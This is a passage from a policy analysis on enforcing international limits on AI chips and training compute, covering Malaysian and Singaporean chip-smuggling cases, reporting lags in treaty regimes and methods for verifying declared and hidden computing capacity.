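Since 14 July 2025, two months after the shipment to Shanghai, Malaysia has required a permit for AI chips that leave the country or pass through it. The rule is therefore a check on re-exports, not an import licence. The trade ministry described it as covering all exports of high-performance American AI chips, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*.

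The legal text appears narrower. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) reads it as requiring 30 days' notice only if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the chips may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. On that reading, a trader could send servers to a Chinese internet company for ordinary AI work without telling the ministry. Breaking the rule carries fines of up to 20 million ringgit for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

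An exporter applying for a permit must also show a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin and the manufacturer's export classification, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. This usefully links the two countries' controls, because Malaysia would not have to judge by itself whether a shipment of American chips is allowed.

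The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. He announced a law that would require data centres to disclose their GPU imports, electricity use, operators, locations and largest cloud customers. The government would monitor data centres for as long as they operate, not only when it approves them. The bill should reach parliament in 2027.

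The plan covers only GPUs subject to American export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That scope is enough for preventing smuggling but would not be for a national ceiling on computing power, because the government would have no count of Chinese-made chips or less powerful American ones.

Customers are harder to identify than chips. The ministry did not yet know which Chinese companies Malaysian data centres serve, and most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. Many operators offer colocation, which means they provide the building, power and cooling while tenants install their own servers. These operators may not know who uses the chips, so a disclosure law would have to apply to tenants too.

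Electricity use can reveal a large discrepancy in the number of chips, but it can't replace a count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000 watts, and that neither always draws its full rating. Seven megawatts could therefore supply 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s at full power, or a larger number of partly idle chips, excluding cooling and other equipment. If a company claimed to have 10,000 H100s but had re-exported 3,000, it could blame its low electricity use on slow business. The minister has not said whether operators would have to disclose serial numbers or admit inspectors.

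### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has brought the most visible prosecutions, charging people with lying to suppliers rather than with breaking American export rules. Its foreign minister has said that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). But defrauding a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own law.

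The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that prosecutors accuse executives at the Aperia group of deceiving Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by saying that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The servers, which probably contained restricted Nvidia chips, went on to Malaysia.

In November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, who was the director of one company and chief operating officer of another. The two companies had bought 917 servers worth more than $100 million from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If each server held eight chips, the purchases would total more than 7,000 chips, over a quarter of Maravia's yearly import ceiling.

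No court has yet decided the case. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive has pleaded not guilty. Reporters have since traced some of Aperia's purchases beyond what the charges cover. RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that servers Dell had sold to Aperia appeared in Shanghai as collateral for a loan. A person familiar with the sale confirmed this from the serial numbers. It is still unknown how the servers got from Singapore to Shanghai.

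Aperia's 22 Dell servers were among 193 machines in the same set of loan papers, according to ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР*. The rest came from Super Micro and Gigabyte. An import licence in Singapore would probably not have stopped the sale, because the alleged lie was about the end user, and the same lie would have gone on the licence application. A check at the supposed end user's address a few months later might have stopped it.

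### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed's case is better known than Aperia's but less clear. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded the company in Singapore in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ widely. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Bloomberg found about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment in trade records. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* describes a Reuters investigation that added up $13.3 billion in contracts from internal approvals. Both figures could be right, because a company can sign contracts for servers that never arrive. The contracts involve a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, but Reuters could not tell from them who used the computing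 power and found no evidence in them that the hardware went to China.

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into the cloud company Megaspeed in 2024. It asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean authorities the next month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. On 23 November 2026 the department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to supply it and will probably not get one (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

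The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Singapore's police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over suspected false declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company. Several of her associates have ties to the Shanghai data centre where the smuggled Blackwell rack stood, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

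Malaysia's response shows how little an importing country can do without a suitable law. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November Johari said he could not see which law would apply if Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had bought GPUs for its own data centres. The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the subsidiary had re-exported any chips. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that after the American listing, Malaysia gave its data centres non-binding advice not to host or serve the seven listed companies.

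### Chips that report their own location

A chip that could prove its location would make many later inspections unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible method in which a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

The method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 km away. Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, is roughly 3,800 km from Shanghai, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Johor. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The test is less useful near a border, because a chip within 500 km of Johor could also be in Singapore or much of Sumatra.

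The greater danger is that someone could extract the key from a chip in Shanghai and install it in a cheap computer in Johor, which would then respond in the chip's place and make the chip appear to be in Johor. A chip disconnected from the internet can't respond. A missing response doesn't by itself prove a violation, but regulators could require the operator to show an inspector any chip that stops responding.

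The law has been slow to adopt location verification for chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require it on advanced chips that American companies export. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could show data-centre operators where their chips were. Operators can choose whether to install it, so it helps an honest company track its chips but does little to stop a smuggler. The Legal 500's account of the American rule of November 2026 describes checks on customers and owners but no duty to verify a chip's location.

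Importing countries may also object to foreign-controlled tracking. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shut-off features in a chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Importing countries would probably accept the technology more readily if they ran the servers that send the challenges and shared only the results.

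### Comparing sales, customs records and installed chips

In Maravia's first year, the exporter recorded 3,000 more H100-equivalents than Maravia did. This mirror comparison was simple because both countries counted the same chips in the same unit, but real records of the AI chip trade are much harder to compare.

Sales records show who paid for chips but not where the chips went. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically went there for use in the country's data centres, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Comparing Nvidia's Singapore sales with Singapore's imports would therefore have shown a large gap even without any smuggling. Nvidia's next annual accounts assigned sales to the country of the customer's headquarters, which is an even poorer guide to where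 the chips are. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98% of its revenue.

Customs statistics record goods crossing borders, but their categories are too broad to identify AI hardware. The international six-digit code for servers, 847150, covers both an ordinary office server and a machine with eight H100s. Bare chips, circuit boards and complete servers also have different codes. If Taiwan sent 8,000 chips to a factory in Mexico, which built them into 1,000 servers and shipped them to Maravia, Taiwan's statistics would show no chips going to Maravia, and Maravia's would show 1,000 computers from Mexico. If the servers passed through a warehouse in a third country, that country might record them as both an import and an export, and adding up all countries' imports would then count them twice.

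A separate customs code for AI servers would solve part of this problem, particularly if traders also had to declare the number of chips and their TPP. The monthly reports that the United States now requires for some shipments contain these figures.

A count of the chips installed in the country would be the best check on both kinds of record, but outsiders can see only some of those chips. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that Reuters searched hundreds of Chinese tender documents and found ten institutions that had obtained restricted chips inside complete servers. Reuters could not tell whether the sellers had imported the servers before the restrictions took effect.

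Loan records have similar gaps. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports on a Chinese credit registry in which companies listed up to 764 servers and computing modules. One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989×10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or about 9.7×10<sup>14</sup> each, which is close to an H100's top speed. Reuters could not establish from the registry whether the chips were prohibited, or how and when they entered China. Chips of similar speed were legal to sell there until late 2023. The registry also leaves out servers that nobody used to raise money.

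Estimates of China's total stock of restricted chips therefore differ greatly. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that American officials put it at about 25,000 in mid-2025, while Chinese companies were planning data centres for 115,000. Other experts thought smugglers might have brought in hundreds of thousands, according to the Arabic summary of The New York Times' reporting. A rival checking China's declared imports against these figures could find full compliance or a large breach, depending on which figure it used.

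### Models that arrive as files or stay abroad

At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer them in about 11 minutes, and they would fit on a portable drive. Customs officers have little chance of finding such a file in encrypted internet traffic or a traveller's luggage.

The importing country has a better chance of checking a model at the data centre where it runs. It could require anyone who runs a foreign frontier model on a large scale to have a hosting licence. The applicant would attach the exporting government's authorisation and register the model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If the exporting country had declared a limit of two transfers a year and a third company in Maravia applied for a licence, the ministry could ask the exporting government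 which two transfers it had authorised. An inspector could later recalculate the fingerprint to check that the data centre was running the registered model.

Fingerprints are easy to evade, however. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different fingerprint, so an operator could slightly retrain an unauthorised model and register the result as its own. Secure areas inside chips could help prove which model is running, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A registered model can also have unregistered copies, which inspectors would have to look for in data centres that had not applied for a licence.

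Some governments already register models or their developers for other reasons. The EU's AI Act generally requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it offers a general-purpose model. China has required developers to register many public generative AI services since 2023, mainly to control content. A government could use such a register to ask about the origin and transfer of a model's weights. But these systems are designed to regulate products that developers offer to the public, so a company that uses a model only internally may never appear in them.

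When a foreign company offers its model as a remote service, the importing country has no model file to inspect. It could require the provider to register and report how many customers it has in the country and how much text the model produces for them. Payments through domestic banks would give a rough check on these figures. The exporting country would have to rely on the same provider, so a mirror comparison of the two governments' totals would reveal few errors, because both totals could be wrong in the same way.

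Identity checks could make the provider's count more reliable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these checks technically straightforward for a single cloud provider but notes that customers can divide their work among several providers or countries. It cites a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip use and give a warning when it reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Model providers could do the same with the text their models generate for each customer. They would need to share totals to catch a customer who used several providers, and someone in Maravia could still connect through another country or buy access from a reseller there.

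### Openly published weights

Importer-side checks do not work for openly published weights. Suppose a developer publishes a model in a country that allows two transfers a year, and 40 companies in Maravia are running it by December. The exporting country could count one transfer for the publication, 40 for the foreign users, or none because it authorised none. The companies may have copied the file from one another or from a website in a third country, and Maravia cannot match any of the copies to an export authorisation.

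A country can still restrict what people do with an open model, for example by requiring a licence for large public services that run it. It can also limit the number of chips, which limits how many copies can run at once. At one byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. A country with 1,000 such servers could run about 1,000 copies, however many people had downloaded the file. A ceiling on installed chips therefore limits the use of open models more than a ceiling on model imports does. But a chip ceiling does not stop anyone from running one copy, which may be enough for some dangerous uses.

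### Whose limit the importer is enforcing

An importer that wants more chips has little reason to enforce another country's cap. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A strict inspection programme could drive away customers, while the benefits would go mostly to the United States. Buying restricted American chips is not illegal in China, and lenders with government ties have accepted them as security for loans.

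Threats can change this calculation. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Malaysia has good reason to take this seriously because the United States is its largest foreign investor and the source of the chips its data centres need. But a government that acts mainly under threat may do only enough to satisfy the country threatening it. The gap between how Malaysia's ministry presented its permit rule and what the legal text requires could be an example, although the ministry may apply the rule more broadly than the lawyers expect.

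An importer has more reason to enforce a limit it declared itself, because it would lose credibility if its own records showed a breach. Malaysia also has a domestic reason to stop re-exports. It wants the chips to support local data centres and jobs, which they can't do if smugglers remove them after a few weeks.

Even so, a self-declared limit gives a government more reason to make some checks than others. If the limit applies to chips installed in the country, each re-exported chip makes room for another, so stopping smugglers does not help the government stay within the limit. Maravia avoids this problem by counting chips that arrive and not subtracting those that leave, but this gives it a reason to undercount arrivals when operators want more chips than the limit allows. The ministry that enforces the limit may also be responsible for attracting investment. Malaysia's trade ministry,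 for example, handles both investment and export permits for chips. Maravia could instead have its customs service or an independent auditor count the chips, and let the exporting country see the serial numbers.

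## How reporting lags weaken a limit

Even if Maravia's customs officers count every chip correctly, other countries may learn the total too late to respond. The members of CITES had this problem in November 2002, when they met to discuss wildlife quotas that countries appeared to have exceeded. The US paper that CITES published for the meeting had to use trade records from 1999, the most recent year with complete data, so the trade it described was already 34 to 46 months old.

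### How the delay builds up

A reporting lag has four parts: the length of the reporting period, the time a country takes to file, the time the receiving body takes to process the report, and the time needed to reconcile conflicting records.

Shortest delay = time to file + time to process + time to reconcile

Longest delay = length of the reporting period + shortest delay

Suppose Maravia reports once a year and files three months after the year ends. The receiving body takes two months to check the report, and Maravia and its chip supplier take another four to work out why their figures differ. Other countries would wait nine months for a settled figure that includes a chip that arrived on 31 December, but 21 months for one that arrived on 1 January. Reporting every six months would cut the longest delay to 15 months and leave the shortest at nine.

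The table covers only the reporting period and the time to file.

| Report | Period covered | Deadline | Age of an event at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments under the US rule of November 2026 | 1 month | First business day of the next month | Up to about 1 month |
| Drug imports and exports | 3 months | 1 month after the quarter | 1–4 months |
| New START weapons data | 6 months | Twice a year | Up to 6 months, plus time to file |
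| Yearly narcotic drug statistics | 12 months | 30 June | 6–18 months |
| Ozone treaty data | 12 months | 30 September | 9–21 months |
| CITES trade reports | 12 months | 31 October | 10–22 months |
| Emissions in Paris Agreement transparency reports | 2 years | Normally 2 years after the last year covered | 24–48 months |

The International Narcotics Control Board's *Quarterly statistics of imports and exports of substances in Schedule II* (2024), a form for psychotropic substances, gives the drug reporting deadline, and the 1961 narcotics treaty sets the same deadline. UNEP's *Article 7* gives the reporting rule of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the database of nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia updated every six months. Russia suspended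 its participation in February 2023, and New START expired three years later.

Many countries miss their deadlines. Of the 198 countries and other parties that owed ozone data for 2024, 74 had filed by the voluntary date of 30 June 2025, 170 by the September deadline and 194 by the end of October, according to UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/8*. The parties meet each year at about that time and declare only those that still haven't filed to be in breach. A country that files a few weeks late therefore escapes blame, but the secretariat has no time to analyse its figures before the meeting. UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) estimates that this delays by at least half a year the check on whether the country kept within its limits.

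Small mistakes slow down processing too. Fifteen parties left blank cells in their ozone reports for 2023, and the secretariat had to ask whether they meant zero. Some countries take months to answer. In 2012, more than 70 parties left blanks. The secretariat has since introduced an online form that asks countries to confirm that a blank means zero, which is probably the easiest way to speed up a report.

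Reconciling countries' reports can take longer than filing them. In April 2025 the ozone secretariat told importing countries what exporters had recorded sending them in 2023, so the shipments were by then between 15 and 28 months old. Seventy-nine importing countries had not named the source of all their imports for that year, which made it harder to compare their records with the exporters' records.

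A country that stops reporting can gain even more time. Vitale and colleagues explain that CITES may recommend suspending trade with a member that fails to report for three consecutive years without a good reason. A country that reported none of its trade from 2023 onward would miss its third deadline in October 2026, almost four years after the first unreported shipments.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

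If AI limits followed the CITES timetable, other countries would learn of an event after 10 to 22 months. The size of the largest training runs would grow a great deal in that time:

Growth during the delay = yearly growth factor<sup>months of delay ÷ 12</sup>

Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a newer figure of a doubling about every six months, or about fourfold a year.

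| Delay | Growth at fourfold a year | Growth at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 months | 3.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 22 months | 13 times | 19 times |

Suppose a rival at the frontier limits its training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because Maravia has declared the same ceiling. If Maravia's developer breaks the ceiling in January and the rival finds out 22 months later, the rival has given up the chance to train models with 13 to 19 times as much compute. Shortages of power or chips could slow growth in frontier training compute, but even if it only doubled each year, it would be 3.6 times as large after 22 months.

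A developer can also build a cluster and finish a large training run before the first report is due. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. If the chips for such a cluster arrived on 31 December, the developer could exceed the ceiling by the end of May, five months before the first annual report to mention them. Construction takes longer if the developer also needs a new building and power supply.

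A late report can still deter a government that cares about its reputation or expects to need more chips later. It does much less to deter one that expects a short lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage.

### Why nuclear inspectors have different deadlines for different materials

The IAEA bases the speed of its checks on how quickly a country could make a weapon. Its 2001 safeguards glossary gives an estimated conversion time for each material, which is how long a country would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. A timeliness goal then sets how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of a significant quantity, which is roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg for plutonium).

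| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the country already has the necessary secret factories and has practised with substitute materials. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the bomb. Even so, a country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, about three weeks before inspectors would have to detect the diversion to meet their one-month goal. The goals determine how often inspectors visit, and the agency can relax them for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

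An AI inspectorate could set its deadlines in a similar way, from the time a cluster would need to reach the declared ceiling.

| H100s working on one run | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 days |
| 47,000 | 62 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A quarterly report filed within a month would reveal a run on 10,000 chips well before it reached the ceiling, provided the report included unfinished runs. The report could come too late for a run on 47,000 chips, Maravia's entire stock, and almost certainly would for one on 100,000. Large clusters would therefore need much more frequent checks than small ones. The comparison with nuclear material is limited because the IAEA knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model.

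### Notice before the event

Requiring advance notice is the most effective way to shorten the lag. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a country must provide preliminary information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build the facility or authorises its construction. Under an older rule, countries could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran went back to the older rule in 2007, over the agency's objections, and did not disclose its enrichment plant at Fordow until September 2009, when construction was well under way.

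If Maravia's developer gave 30 days' notice of a 150-day training run, other governments would have 180 days to ask questions before the model was finished. Notice is even more important for exports of model weights, because nobody can recall them once they have been sent.

A developer that plans to cheat won't send a notice, but if the rules require one, any large run without it is already a breach. Inspectors who discover such a run don't first have to prove that it exceeded the ceiling.

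The main burden of giving notice falls on honest developers, which would have to reveal their plans and might have to wait for a reply. Developers also change their plans often, so the figures in a notice may be wrong by the time training ends. Keeping notices confidential would protect some trade secrets, but other governments would have to trust the body receiving the notices to warn them of problems.

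Reporting an event soon after it happens is less intrusive. The 1991 START I treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to report each change in their weapons data within five days, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. They also exchanged full data every six months, which could expose changes that one side had failed to report. Maravia could report every delivery of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents within five days and file a full count twice a year.

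### Running totals and automatic meters

A running total like the one on CITES permits shows, before the next shipment leaves, how much of a limit remains, but it counts the quantity licensed rather than the quantity shipped. If a Maravian operator held a licence for 5,000 chips and never bought them, the total would be 5,000 too high until the ministry cancelled the licence. Buyers who saw the allowance running out might also rush to order chips they didn't yet need.

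Automatic meters could reduce the delay to hours by reporting a data centre's electricity use, or the number of operations its chips perform, without an official having to file anything. However, tamper-resistant meters for chips are probably still years from wide use, and detailed readings would let a rival see when a developer was training a model. To avoid revealing this, the monitoring body could receive the readings immediately but publish only monthly totals. It would also have to investigate every lost connection, because a network failure and a deliberate disconnection look the same from outside.

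### Early figures that change later

Countries can file sooner if they are allowed to correct their figures later, but the corrections can be very large. Nigeria first reported that it had consumed hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerant gases, equivalent to 2.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020. It later raised the figure to 13.3 million. Its customs service did not have separate codes for the gases, and a later survey found far more of them in use.

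The correction also affects Nigeria's future limit, which depends partly on its average consumption from 2020 to 2022. The revised figures roughly double that average, from 9.5 million to 19.3 million tonnes. The treaty's Implementation Committee recommended in July 2025 that the parties accept the change, after Nigeria supplied invoices for all of it. A country that wanted a looser AI limit could likewise claim that it had undercounted its chips in the baseline year, so a late increase in a baseline needs stronger evidence than an ordinary correction.

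The ozone secretariat used to let countries mark their data as provisional, and more and more of them did. UNEP reports two objections: the committee that judges compliance could not do so without final figures, and countries could use the label to avoid the procedure for changing a baseline. The committee therefore agreed that the secretariat would stop treating any figures as provisional. Countries can still correct mistakes, but every figure counts as official from the day it arrives.

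That rule can also lead a country to withdraw its data. Côte d'Ivoire had sent provisional HFC data for 2023, but withdrew them when the secretariat told it that the committee would have to review its request, which left the secretariat with no HFC figure from the country for that year. For AI chips, an early figure with a stated margin of error would be more useful than no figure, as long as the country could not use the margin to excuse a breach.

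### Mistakes that faster reporting creates

Shorter reporting periods produce more false discrepancies. If 1,500 chips leave the exporting country on 25 January and arrive in Maravia on 5 February, a monthly comparison shows 1,500 missing chips in January and 1,500 extra in February. A yearly comparison shows no gap. Reports based on permits make this worse. CITES permits are valid for six months, so the exporting and importing countries would often record the same shipment in different months if they reported monthly.

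More frequent tests also raise more false alarms. The IAEA usually accepts up to a 5% chance that a statistical test of a country's accounts will indicate missing material when none is missing. With one test a year at the 5% level, a receiving body monitoring 50 honest countries would expect two or three false alarms a year. With independent monthly tests, it would expect 30 a year, and each country would have a 46% chance of at least one.

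The body could bring each country's yearly risk of a false alarm back to 5% by allowing false alarms in only 0.43% of monthly tests, but it would then miss more small diversions. It would do better to use monthly figures to decide when to ask questions, and to wait for corrected figures before declaring a breach. It can leave a gap of a few hundred chips until the yearly accounts, but it should inspect within days if the gap is large enough for a prohibited training run.

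## Checking a training cap and finding undeclared computing capacity

Quick reports help other countries only if they are true. Maravia, the imaginary country, has 47,000 H100-equivalents and a ceiling of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per training run, and its developer reports that its largest run used half of that. A sceptical neighbour would want to know whether the declared chips did what the developer reports, and whether anyone in Maravia did a large amount of undeclared computing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues treat these as separate tasks and divide the second by whether the undeclared computing takes place in a known data centre or a hidden one.

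A developer that wants to break the cap will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch nine out of ten violations in declared data centres but only three out of ten at hidden sites, the developer would build a hidden site. Better inspections of the declared data centres would then hardly change its chance of being caught.

### What the declared data centres did

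The table compares the main ways to check declared computing. The readiness column mostly follows *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which graded 20 mechanisms in April 2026. The entry on network measurements follows Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What it can show | What a rival could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | The declared chips are there and stay there | Number and type of chips, layout, security | Usable now |
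| Workload logs | How much chip time the declared jobs account for | Customers, size and timing of projects | Usable now if the operator is honest |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | The declared jobs gave the declared results | The model, its code and its training data, unless a secure site protects them | Needs research |
| Power measurements | The chips worked about as hard as declared | When large runs take place | Usable now for rough checks |
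| Network measurements | The traffic between chips fits the declared jobs | Possibly the data in the traffic | Needs research and new devices |
| Security features in chips | Which code and data the chips used | Little if the features work, a great deal if they fail | Needs research |

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras that show whether any chips leave. But they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or running one for customers, and regular visits to many sites take a lot of staff. Nuclear inspectors have worked under similar conditions for decades, with an escort from the host country to make sure they see only what the inspection covers.

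Inspectors can learn more from workload logs, in which an operator records every job, how many chips it used and for how long. They check whether enough time is unaccounted for to fit a prohibited run. Maravia's 47,000 chips provide about 100 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million. If inspectors can confirm jobs that fill two-thirds of the hours, too few remain for such a run, even at 60% utilisation. But a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the time to rule it out.

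The log is still the operator's own record, so inspectors need to test it, for example by repeating a small part of the training. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it. Inspectors could pick some snapshots at random, run the declared code and data from each one, and check whether the result approximately matches the next snapshot. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments and 5% are false. Re-running 60 random segments would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one false segment, using 0.6% of the original run's computation.

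A successful re-run is good evidence that the declared job took place, but the same chips may also have done other work. A dishonest developer may be able to invent snapshots that pass the test. Researchers have proposed further tests to detect invented snapshots, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved.

Re-running also requires a developer's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues propose doing it in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides help to secure. The inspectors' side would supply and guard the chips so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control everything that left the building, perhaps allowing only a yes-or-no result. Human inspectors could design better tests if they saw intermediate results, but they would remember what they saw. If both sides trusted an AI system, it could do the testing instead and have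 its memory wiped afterwards.

Power meters provide a check independent of the operator's log. If the log shows that half the chips were idle but the building drew as much power as at full load, the log is probably wrong. Software can also try to recognise the type of work from power use, network traffic and similar measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites programs that identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

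Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are training runs, and the software misclassifies one in twenty of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs along with about 50 other jobs. Inspectors could use the software to decide which jobs to examine, but couldn't treat its results as proof.

Network traffic is more distinctive, because training a large model requires far more communication between chips than running a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using this difference to restrict training. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow connection to the outside. Each group could run a finished model, but the groups could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors would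 need access to the cables but not to the developer's code. The limit will become less effective as developers learn to train over slower connections, and some start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over the internet.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record traffic without reading it. A device would calculate a short code from each piece of data that enters or leaves a data centre and store it with a timestamp. If inspectors later asked about a job, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the stored codes. The method could expose undeclared work in a known data centre, but it isn't designed to find hidden data centres.

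Chips with built-in security features could provide the most direct evidence. A chip that starts only with approved software could keep a signed record of the code and data it used, and inspectors could check the record without seeing the data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used an early version of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI systems confidentially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, however, that current versions do not yet protect work spread over several AI chips, which is how developers train every large model.

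A government that owns the chips can also take its time attacking them. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Some flaws are in the hardware itself, so the only fix is to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends a lower standard, under which a device must reveal tampering but doesn't have to withstand every attack.

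### Tracing chips to their owners

None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find one, investigators can start with the chip factories. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and only three companies make the fast memory that these chips need. With so few manufacturers, governments could realistically follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. They would then have to search only for chips sold before the tracking began.

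Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch was looking only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a more thorough search would probably find more. It had identified the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78% of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners.

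Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could perform about 3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest cap in the published proposals. Ownership records alone therefore can't rule out a violation of any of those caps, although most of the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners.

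Sales records may also reveal government projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable suppliers at some stage. Inspectors could check a sample of the records, so suppliers would not have to hand over their full customer lists.

### What satellites can find

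A large data centre is easy to spot from above because of its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s turn nearly all of their 10 megawatts into heat, which usually requires rows of cooling towers or large water chillers. The building can be as small as 2,000 square metres, and few commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

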